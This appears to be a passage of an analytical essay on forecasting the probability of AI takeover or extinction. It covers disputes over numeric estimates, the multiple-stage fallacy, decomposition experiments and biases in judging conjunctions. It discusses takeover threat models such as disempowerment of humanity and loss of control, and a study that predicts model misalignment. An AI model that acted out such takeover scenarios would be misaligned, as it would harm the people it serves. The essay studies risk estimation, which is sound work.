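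That conclusion is too strong. Most of the noise in the example comes from giving the two forecasters different events. If both answered the same set of questions, about a hundred thousand questions would be enough under either score, and only about a thousand of those would be about events with a probability below 1%. Earthquake researchers work with tests of that size. But nobody has a thousand past cases that resemble an AI takeover, so the objection about reference classes still holds.

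Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, raised a related concern that people may find and spread some arguments more readily than others. Sempere objected to estimates as high as 80% by 2070 but still considered the risk important.

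### Why the estimates vary so much

Having plenty of past cases doesn't guarantee a usable estimate either. The blogger titotal gives the example of terrorism in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Researchers compiled data on more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that deaths followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an attack rarer by a constant factor. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years.

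titotal does the calculation to show why nobody should trust it. The data cover about three powers of ten, and the extrapolation adds another seven. The slope also changed during those 50 years, with an exponent that ranged from 1.5 to 3. Over seven powers of ten, the difference between those two slopes changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion. The record of deaths caused by AI is much thinner, and it comes from systems unlike the ones people fear.

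Guesses about probabilities also lack natural limits. Someone who has never looked up Tanzania's population still knows that it is below 20 billion and above that of a microstate, which limits how wrong their guess can be. The probability of extinction could be one in ten or one in a hundred billion, and AI experts in one survey gave answers across that whole range when asked about the next five years.

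Trying not to seem overconfident can make an estimate's error larger. titotal imagines a man who gives a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years a 5% chance, because he knows little about volcanoes and wants to be modest. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high. People can be very unsure of an event's exact probability and still be right to think it extremely unlikely.

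titotal's other reasons include made-up inputs, anchoring on a number heard earlier, errors that compound over several steps, and groupthink, in which people settle near a prominent thinker's guess out of deference. titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. But these errors do not all push in the same direction. A film about killer robots might raise someone's estimate, while a habit of expecting the future to resemble the present might lower it. The list is therefore a reason to distrust low estimates as well as high ones.

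### What refusing a number leaves out

In a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay, Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argued that everyone who gives advice about AI makes predictions, whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments not to restrict AI development, and write that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. Hickman asked by how much. Their essay also mentions that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her 15% estimate optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor commented that it was about a thousand times too high for that, which suggests they would only call an estimate optimistic if it were about 0.015% or lower.

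Stating probabilities as numbers lets other people check a forecaster. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Metaculus users raised their probability of an invasion from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. In January, President Biden called an invasion "a distinct possibility", which could have meant any of those probabilities. This example doesn't rebut Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept geopolitical forecasting, but Hickman gives another about AI. In it, one person puts the risk of extinction through AI at one in a million, and the chance of a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the American power grid for a day at 1%. Another person puts them at 10% and 80%. If the attack happened, the first person would raise their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand, and the second would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

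Because the figures are explicit, anyone can see that the first person's are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk afterwards, is already one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Nobody could find that mistake if the person had moved from "negligible" to "small". But Narayanan and Kapoor are asking for a justification of the numbers, and consistent numbers can still be baseless.

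Hickman's examples also don't address Gold's complaint that a percentage from an AI researcher sounds like an expert estimate. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just “a report of subjective uncertainty”*, imagines a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust, then admits the number was a guess. The client would feel misled even if the adviser had sincerely believed it. Valentine suggests that AI researchers explain that no good models exist before giving their number, but expects others to quote the number without the explanation.

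### Uncertainty in both directions

Aryeh Englander, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, objected in a comment on AI as Normal Technology that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful. Englander accepts the essay's advice to choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, but asks why those policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

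Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to answering this in a footnote to their essay about the burden of evidence. They argue that advocates of restrictive policies must defend the high estimates they use to justify limiting people's freedom, including against the charge that those estimates are inflated. Low estimates used to justify restrictions would need the same scrutiny. This is a reason for a government to demand more evidence before it restricts AI, but it does not support the claim that restrictions would raise the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast without a reference class.

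The premise about legitimacy can also support restrictions. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, observes in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that the people who bear most of the risk from AI don't make the decisions. A government that lets companies build something potentially lethal also exposes citizens to danger on the basis of a belief they could reasonably reject. Véliz is otherwise close to Narayanan and Kapoor and thinks forecasts vary so much because people are clueless. Yet she too makes a judgement about likelihood, since she considers the superforecasters' low estimates probably closer to the truth.

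Another commenter on the blog doubted that a single probability of doom would help policymakers, even if it were accurate, because policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk. For asteroids, analysts can first estimate the risk if nobody intervenes, and then the effect of deflecting one. AI has no such clear baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of making a product. Forecasts conditional on particular policies would address this, but they would need the same kind of justification as any other forecast of extinction.

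### Choosing policies across a range

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* applies this distinction to regulators who lack the information to assign probabilities. These regulators can still compare how policies would perform across a range of probabilities.

In the invented example below, a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000 units. Building resilience costs 1 unit and removes 30% of the risk, while restricting AI development costs 20 units and removes 80%. Each entry is the policy's cost plus the remaining expected loss.

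| Probability of catastrophe without a new policy | 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Build resilience | 1.1 | 8 | 36 | 71 |
| Restrict development | 20 | 22 | 30 | 40 |

One way to choose a policy is to limit regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best choice at a given probability. If the probability could be anything from 0.01% to 5%, resilience is the safest choice because it is never more than 6 units worse than the best policy, while restriction and doing nothing could each be about 20 units worse. If the range extends to 10%, resilience could be 31 units worse, and restriction becomes the safest choice. The switch happens when the top of the range reaches almost 8%. This method doesn't require a single probability, but the choice of where the range ends may still determine the policy.

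Narayanan and Kapoor's own test is stricter, because it requires a policy to be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. In the example, resilience passes this test only if it has other benefits, which they believe it does. Their 2026 follow-up in AI as Normal Technology, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, cites a 2019 report from a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank. That report warned of a pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. Narayanan and Kapoor accept calculations of expected benefit for pandemics but reject them for extinction through AI.

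A policy whose only benefit is preventing an AI takeover can't pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test, however well it works. Rejecting all such policies makes sense only if a takeover is very unlikely or the policies would do more harm than good. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* argues that drastic interventions would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. It assigns no probabilities and describes what they see as the median outcome, but a policy that suits the median outcome can be a poor choice if a less likely outcome is far worse. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes that speculative risks can form a separate category. The project's members include Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of Carlsmith's more pessimistic reviewers.

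People with very different estimates can still agree on some measures. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), co-written by Kapoor, supports independent audits, openness from developers and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own. (AI 2027 is a scenario of extremely rapid AI progress.) In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to start building their capacity to regulate now, because this takes a long time and waiting for certainty could leave too little time. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) also recommends having the resources to act early and rules that can change quickly. These proposals assume that dangerous AI is likely enough to justify the expense, and that warning signs will appear while governments can still respond.

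### Intervals and capability thresholds

An analyst can also state an interval, such as 1% to 3%, and treat every value in it as permissible. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. In the table's example, resilience is the best policy at every value from 1% to 3%, so the analyst doesn't need a more exact number. Resilience also beats doing nothing whenever the probability is above about 0.33%, so people who agree that the risk is higher than that can choose resilience over inaction without settling whether the risk is 1% or 50%.

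Wide intervals are less helpful. Each of the three policies is best for some probabilities between 0.1% and 10%, so the analyst needs another rule to choose between them. A cautious analyst might compare their costs at 10%, the least favourable value for all three. This rule favours restriction, and the lower end of the interval has no effect on the choice.

The limits of an interval need as much justification as a single number. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing technology within a decade that humanity could not be confident of surviving would call for precautions and urgent research. The 1% may seem modest, as the 5% for Yellowstone did, but it still needs justification.

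Most AI companies' safety frameworks already use capability thresholds, which tie rules to something testers can observe. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider limits on risk itself more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds.

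With a capability threshold, a company doesn't have to forecast when a capability will arrive, but someone still has to judge how likely harm is once a system has it. Suppose a company accepts a 0.1% annual chance of disaster and sets its threshold at the capability level where it estimates the chance to be that high. If the true chance at that level is 1%, the company can follow its rule and still run ten times the risk it meant to accept. Koessler and colleagues want regulators to explore explicit risk thresholds as well, because they consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

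## Does splitting a scenario into stages make the estimate better or worse?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject all estimates of the probability of extinction, whatever the method. A narrower criticism applies only to estimates that multiply the probabilities of a chain of stages, and it comes mainly from people who think the risk of an AI takeover is high. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of such a takeover, named the error the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone commits it by listing many stages on the way to an event, giving each one too low a probability, and multiplying these to get a tiny probability for the event.

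Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by Nate Silver, a statistician famous for predicting elections. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. A 50% chance at each stage gives a 1.6% chance of passing all six, and Silver put Trump's chances at about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

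The blogger Jeff Kaufman, whose own work Yudkowsky had criticised, quotes the diagnosis in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). It has three parts:

- People multiply the wrong probabilities. The figure for each stage should assume that every earlier stage has already happened, but people tend to judge it from the world as it looks today. Even those who know the rule adjust too little, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one would.
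- They overlook other routes. If an event can happen without one of the listed stages, the product leaves out part of its probability.
- They choose probabilities near the middle of the scale. A long enough list will then make anything look improbable, and a sceptic has a motive to lengthen it.

By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him about 75%. This fits the first part of the diagnosis, since Trump was no longer the outsider he had been the previous summer. The original 2% is harder to fault. If Trump's chance after four stages was 75%, an overall chance of 2% requires a 2.7% chance of passing the first four, or about 40% for each stage. Someone could consistently have believed those numbers in August 2015, and we can't conclude from one nomination that they were too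 low.

### How errors build up along a chain

Suppose that every stage truly has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, and that a cautious forecaster puts each at 65%.

| Number of stages | Product at 80% each | Product at 65% each | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 51% | 27% | 1.9 times |
| 6 | 26% | 7.5% | 3.5 times |
| 10 | 11% | 1.3% | 8 times |

An error that would hardly matter in a single judgement makes the six-stage estimate less than a third of what it should be. But a pull towards the middle can also make the product too high. If each of six stages truly has a 20% chance and the forecaster says 35%, the product is 0.18% when it should be 0.0064%, almost thirty times too high. So Yudkowsky's third point means a chain understates the risk only if the stages are in fact likely. Someone who thinks each stage is a serious obstacle to a takeover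 could use the same point to argue that the usual estimates are too high.

*Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* applies the criticism to Carlsmith's six premises. Soares argues there that trying to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps pushes the answer towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had set out his argument in both six-step and three-step versions, and his 5% estimate lies between these two values. Soares suspects that the 5% came mostly from the multi-step format.

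Soares also tried the six-step version himself. His estimate from three steps was 77%, but his quick answers to all six premises multiplied to only 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he too had failed to raise his later probabilities enough. This is one person's rough guess, but it directly compares his estimates with fewer and more stages. In the earlier comparisons of AI risk estimates, multiplying stages also gave lower numbers than estimating the risk directly, but none of this shows which number is more accurate.

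The later probabilities should be raised because each earlier stage that happens is evidence about the world. Suppose a forecaster is torn between two views of AI. On the first, which she thinks is 25% likely, each of six stages towards catastrophe has a 95% chance of happening, and on the second, each has a 50% chance. Her probability for the first stage is 0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 50%, or 61%. If that stage happens, the first view becomes more credible, so her probability for the next stage should rise, and the same is true after each later stage.

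| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating after each stage | 61% | 67% | 75% | 81% | 87% | 90% | 20% |
| Using today's view throughout | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% | 5% |

The forecaster has the same beliefs in both rows, and failing to update reduces her estimate by a factor of almost four.

Carlsmith agreed with much of this but doubted that it applied equally to every pair of premises. He told Soares that the difficulty of alignment has little to do with how soon advanced AI arrives or how well governments respond to trouble. He thought these premises were linked mostly in forecasters' estimates, because if the first few come true, the people who predicted all of them deserve more trust about the rest. He also thought that a well-built argument should make a shared cause a separate premise. For example, if Trump's skill as a campaigner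 would get him through every stage, a forecaster should estimate how likely he is to have that skill.

### Necessary stages and alternative routes

A risk model is conjunctive if all of its conditions must hold for a catastrophe to happen, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Carlsmith's model as conjunctive and a later argument by Soares as disjunctive.

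Soares and Lifland think that several things must all go right for humanity to survive. As an illustration, Soares supposes that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture that takes the problem seriously (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. This chain and Carlsmith's can't both be complete, because Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe and Soares's 22.5% chance of survival leave 72.5% for outcomes that are neither. Soares recommends building both kinds of chain and then working out why their results conflict.

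Lifland worries that a list of stages encourages readers to ask whether one particular AI system will take over, when safety requires that nobody ever deploys a system that does. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A reader thinking of one developer may find 64% absurdly high for that stage.

Carlsmith replied that Soares's chain depends on an unstated premise that humanity needs all three of the chain's conditions to survive. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. He also denied that his own premises leave out many routes. Almost any takeover scenario includes a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of human control, so requiring those stages excludes few scenarios. The main gaps he saw were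 dangerous systems that someone builds without strong incentives, perhaps out of scientific curiosity, and cases in which alignment is easy but people still get it wrong.

Listing alternative routes to a catastrophe can inflate an estimate, just as listing stages can shrink it. If there are five independent routes, each with a true probability of 3%, the chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%. A forecaster who finds it hard to rate any vivid story below 10% might give each route 10%, which raises the total to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Psychologists have found that spelling out the ways an event could happen tends to make it seem more probable. Motivated forecasters can also add routes to raise the estimate as easily as they can add stages to lower it.

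The mathematics of the chain is sound in any case. For any events A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

so a product of properly conditioned stages is exactly the probability that all of them happen. Kaufman made this point in defence of his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work for him. Yudkowsky had called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman answered that he had made each stage conditional on the ones before it, and that he saw only one plausible route to revival. He was not a motivated sceptic either, since he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up.

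But he conceded that it is hard to imagine having already seen several surprising things happen. An early version of his model also had so many catch-all categories that they alone gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing for "other reasons".

Kaufman's best evidence for splitting an estimate into stages comes from business. Companies often estimate what share of people will complete a purchase by estimating the share who get through each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. But a company can usually count how many people got through similar steps before. The example therefore supports splitting when each part has its own data, which Carlsmith's later premises don't have.

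### Experiments with quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) tested decomposition in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*. They asked 151 students to estimate up to five quantities, such as the number of pounds of tobacco that the United States produced in 1969. About half of them answered directly. The rest answered simpler questions, which for tobacco covered the population, the percentage who smoked and how much each smoker used, and the researchers calculated the estimate from their answers.

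Students who answered in parts did significantly better than those who estimated directly in nine of 13 comparisons, and worse in one. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the estimates made in parts. Answering in parts helped most on the questions that students knew least about.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found less favourable results for splitting. They suspected that it helps mainly when a quantity is very uncertain and too large to grasp. To test this, they had 280 people estimate ten quantities, six of them with seven digits or more, and randomly assigned people to estimate either the quantity directly or its parts. The table shows the average error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the truth divided by the smaller, so a perfect answer has a ratio of 1.

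| Quantity | True answer | Direct estimate | Estimate in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
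| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities and worsened them for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain for large quantities as about twentyfold, based on a median difference of 19.8 between the error ratios with and without splitting. Dividing the ratios instead gives a median gain of about fourfold. Only three of the five improvements were statistically significant on their own. For the small quantities, splitting made the median error about one and a half times as large.

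Some of the failures are easy to explain. People who estimated Argentine immigration in parts had to start with the US population, which they typically got wrong by a factor of almost two. Their estimates of the parts varied as much as other people's direct estimates, and the errors did not cancel out. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that, for splitting to help, the parts must be easier to judge than the whole and their errors should not be strongly correlated. If two factors are both 20% too high, for example, their product is 44% too high.

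The effect of correlation is easy to underestimate. Suppose that each of *n* parts has a typical error factor *f*, and that the correlation between any two errors (measured on a logarithmic scale) is *r*. The typical error factor of the product is then *f* raised to the power

√(*n* × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]).

When a scenario is split into six stages and each stage's estimated probability is off by a factor of two, the product is off by a factor of about 5 if the errors are uncorrelated, 24 if their correlation is 0.5, and 64 if they are perfectly correlated. If a direct guess would be off by a factor of ten, splitting gives a better estimate only in the first case.

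Very small numbers may be as hard to grasp as very large ones. MacGregor and Armstrong give the example of an American's chance of dying of botulism in the next year, which they put at 1 in 100 million. They expected people to guess too high for such small numbers, just as people guess too low for numbers in the billions, but they did not test this. If the chance of an AI takeover is also tiny, direct guesses are probably too high, and splitting might correct them. But someone who doesn't yet know whether the chance is tiny can't use this reasoning.

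### From quantities to probabilities

An estimate of tobacco production can be too high or too low by any factor, so an overestimate of one part can offset an underestimate of another. But a probability can't exceed 100%, so a stage with a true probability of 95% can be overestimated by only about 5%, while it can be underestimated by any factor. Errors in a chain of likely stages therefore tend to lower the product, which is the strongest reason to take Yudkowsky's warning seriously. The quantity experiments can't test the warning because their chains mixed probabilities with populations and rates of use.

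A 2006 review of forecasting research by Lawrence and colleagues found surprisingly little work on decomposition over the previous 25 years, and only a few studies that compared decomposition with a control group that judged the whole. In the successes it describes, forecasters predicted time series, such as sales figures, more accurately by estimating the trend and the seasonal pattern separately. The review also warns that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole or when the extra questions tire people. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, which quotes the review, points out that separating a trend from a seasonal pattern is very different from multiplying the probabilities of events.

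Recent tests on yes-or-no questions have used AI models as forecasters. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models 100 questions about events in December 2024 and tried 37 additions to a plain request for a probability. Three of these were instructions to split the problem, one by event, one by time period and one into the parts of a rough calculation. The table shows how each changed the Brier score (lower is better). The average score for the four models was between 0.21 and 0.23.

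| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Split by period of time | −0.008 | No |
| Split by event | +0.007 | No |
| Split into a rough calculation | +0.008 | No |
| Start from a prior and update on evidence | +0.030 | Yes |

In a second study with six models, an instruction written by superforecasters made the forecasts worse by 0.023, which was also significant. It told the model to think of two or three related statements, give the odds of the event if each were true, and then give final odds. The models may have imitated careful reasoning without doing it, as Schoenegger and colleagues suggest about the instruction to update from a prior. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so these models had little forecasting skill for any method to build on, though current models are much better.

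A later test with stronger models was more favourable to splitting. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, took 500 questions on subjects such as regulation, court cases and wars. For each, an AI agent wrote three to five smaller questions, and a model researched and forecast them. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, saw this material before giving the final answer. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 without the smaller questions to 0.132 with them, and was better with them in 94.4% of random resamplings of the data.

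This is the best result for splitting on questions of this kind, but it doesn't support multiplying the smaller forecasts together, because the model was given them as background and could combine them in any way. It also had extra research, done two days later, so some of the gain may have come from more effort and fresher news. The whole improvement was in calibration, and the forecasts became slightly worse at distinguishing the events that happened from those that did not.

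Another study shows that accuracy depends heavily on how a forecaster combines the parts. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests whether a system can predict, from a language model's training data, that the model will turn out misaligned. Its forecaster splits the judgement into four signals and combines them using a rule learned from past outcomes. It scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking of cases. None of 17 leading AI models scored above 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast.

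When the researchers gave one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same four signals without the learned rule, it ranked the cases by risk almost as well (0.785), but its probabilities were far less well calibrated. Turning the signals into reliable probabilities took training on known outcomes, with gains levelling off at around 1,000 examples. There are no past AI takeovers from which to learn such a rule.

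### Who chooses the stages

In most of these experiments, people judged parts that someone else had chosen. In a side test by Armstrong and colleagues, 11 students split two problems into parts themselves and another 11 received ready-made parts. The students who made their own parts did worse on both problems, although the difference was not statistically significant.

AI models also have trouble picking the right parts in advance. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) had models forecast the same event many times and looked for the factual questions on which those forecasts disagreed. It compared these with the questions a model had named beforehand as decisive. Across 59 basketball games and 15 events from Metaculus, the two lists overlapped less than they would have if the questions had been shuffled between them at random. Before one game, a model asked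 whether free throws would be decisive, but its forecasts differed over how many times one team had forced its opponents to lose the ball in an earlier game.

The study suggests that a list of factors written before any detailed analysis may miss the points the answer depends on. It doesn't show that the models had listed irrelevant factors, because a question can matter a great deal even when every forecast agrees on it. Carlsmith chose his premises after long study, but most of the reviewers who used his method to estimate the risk took the list as given.

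### How far AI scenarios meet the conditions

The published reviews of Carlsmith's report allow a rough check of the condition about correlated errors. The table shows the range of the middle half of the twelve reviewers' answers, excluding blanks and joint answers.

| | Middle half of answers | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 43% to 81% | 1.9 |
| Incentives | 50% to 80% | 1.6 |
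| Alignment difficulty | 30% to 75% | 2.5 |
| High-impact failures | 40% to 90% | 2.3 |
| Disempowerment | 20% to 80% | 4.0 |
| Catastrophe | 70% to 98% | 1.4 |
| Overall estimate | 0.45% to 21% | 47 |

The overall estimates should spread by a factor of about 8 if the answers to different premises were unrelated, and the factor would be about 96 if every reviewer kept the same rank on every premise. The actual factor is 47, which is much closer to 96 on a logarithmic scale. This spread measures disagreement rather than error, but people who are more pessimistic than others about most premises will also tend to be wrong in the same direction on most of them. The takeover estimates therefore appear to break the rule that errors should not be strongly correlated.

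Making the shared cause a premise, as Carlsmith suggested, would help. He and Soares both thought that a sudden jump in AI capabilities would affect several stages at once. A forecaster could estimate the chance of such a jump, work through one chain that assumes it and another that assumes gradual progress, and then average the two results, weighted by that chance. The forecaster with two views of AI did this when she arrived at 20% instead of 5%.

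Also, only some parts of a takeover scenario are easier to judge than the whole. New evidence keeps appearing on timelines and incentives, but nobody has data on whether people could regain control after a trillion-dollar failure, so a separate estimate for that stage is still a guess. SaferAI's models of cyberattacks have more parts that are easier to judge, because criminals attempt many of the steps every day. SaferAI splits a scenario only until an expert can judge the parts, which is close to what MacGregor and Armstrong advise.

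It also matters whether the scenario needs every stage. A narrow scenario, such as an attack by a particular route, needs all of its stages, so multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of that route alone. For a broad outcome such as human extinction, the forecaster has to add the probability of the other routes or show that every route passes through the same stages.

Some considerations make an outcome more likely without being necessary for it, and these fit poorly into a chain of stages. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that starts from a base rate and multiplies the odds by a number for each relevant factor. A base rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. If one factor triples the odds and another doubles them, they become 6 to 9, or 40%. This method doesn't treat every factor as a requirement, but it assumes that the factors are independent given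 whether the outcome occurs. If the second factor only restates the first, the correct odds are 3 to 9, or 25%.

### An experiment that could settle it

*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* proposes an experiment in which four forecasters make 70 forecasts between them, spending 20 minutes on each and choosing at random whether to split the question. This would take each forecaster less than six hours, but 70 forecasts are too few to detect a small effect. In Schoenegger and colleagues' study, the effect of an instruction on the Brier score varied from one forecast to another with a standard deviation of about 0.13. With that much variation, detecting an average difference of 0.01, roughly the gain that Bosse and colleagues found, would take about 1,300 questions, each answered both with and without splitting.

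Yudkowsky's specific claim would be easier to test. If he is right, forecasts for the same event will fall as the number of stages rises. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters to judge an event directly, in three stages or in six, with equal time and the same information. Another group could list the stages needed for the event not to happen. If the six-stage forecasts were lower on average than the three-stage ones, the researchers would know, without waiting for the outcome, that the format was affecting the answer.

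The outcomes would then show which format came closest. The questions should mostly concern unlikely events that require several steps, such as a bill passing two chambers and surviving a court challenge within a year. Suppose there are 1,000 such questions on largely unrelated subjects, and 2% of the events happen. If the forecasts were accurate, their probabilities would add up to about 20. If splitting made each estimate four times too low, they would add up to only five, and the shortfall would be obvious without comparing Brier scores.

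AI forecasters make an experiment of this size practical. Bosse and colleagues' system wrote 1,499 usable questions in less than a week and later determined the answers with an error rate of about 5%. That rate is too high for events that happen only 2% of the time, so people would have to check every event the system reported as having happened and a sample of the rest. Human forecasters would also need to answer at least some of the same questions, because the fallacy concerns how people think, and AI models may not commit it.

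## Do estimates survive a change in how the question is asked?

Yudkowsky complained that people who multiply the probabilities of a long list of stages end up with too small a number. But when people judge a whole story at once, extra detail can make it seem more likely. In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the first question and 0.47% for the second.

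The second number should have been lower than the first, because relations end in every future in which both events happen. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. An invasion gives the two powers a reason to break off relations, which makes the break easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

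The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that the rules of probability apply only to repeatable events, so people who break them when judging a unique case aren't making a mistake. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) tested this objection by asking about the weather on a random day in Ireland, such as how likely it was to be cloudy, or cloudy and cold. People still often rated two conditions together as more likely than one of them alone.

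A story that runs from a rushed product launch to a hacked data centre to an AI takeover may therefore seem more likely than an AI takeover alone, even though it is only one way a takeover could happen. Splitting the story into stages and multiplying their probabilities may instead lower the estimate.

### Routes on the list and routes left off

People tend to judge an event more probable when its component cases are spelled out, which is called the unpacking effect. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked 120 Stanford students to estimate the probabilities of different causes for a randomly chosen death in the United States. Students who judged "natural causes" as a single category gave it 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. With natural causes divided into seven categories, the answers added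 up to 127%. The true share was about 92%, so the first split brought the total closer to the truth, but the finer split overshot it.

Tversky and Koehler's explanation is that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description calls up a certain amount of evidence, which they call its support, *s*. The judged probability of A rather than B is

*s*(A) / [*s*(A) + *s*(B)].

Spelling out the cases of A reminds people of evidence they had overlooked, so *s*(A) tends to rise. Suppose a reader's support is 1 for "AI causes a catastrophe" and 19 for "AI causes no catastrophe", which gives a probability of 5%. If a report describes several routes to catastrophe and raises the first number to 3, the probability rises to 3/22, or about 14%. If the report also describes ways people might prevent a catastrophe and triples the second number to 57, the probability returns to 5%.

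The effect of listing specific cases depends on which ones the writer chooses. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that naming unusual cases can lower the judged probability of the whole category. A list of AI dangers that opens with a machine cooling the planet to run its computers faster might make readers judge a catastrophe less likely.

People also give too little weight to whatever a list omits. In *Fault Trees*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. The full diagram had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People who saw it assigned 7.8% of failures to the last branch and a total of 39% to the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Another group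 saw a diagram without those three branches, so they should have assigned about 47% to "all other problems". They assigned 14%, which added only about a sixth of the missing 39 percentage points. Experienced mechanics also gave the last branch too little.

The car study suggests that allowances for scenarios outside a model, such as Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two, tend to be too small. But if a list contains ways to survive, as in *AI Survival Stories*, forgetting some of them will make the estimate of disaster too high.

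### Percentages and odds

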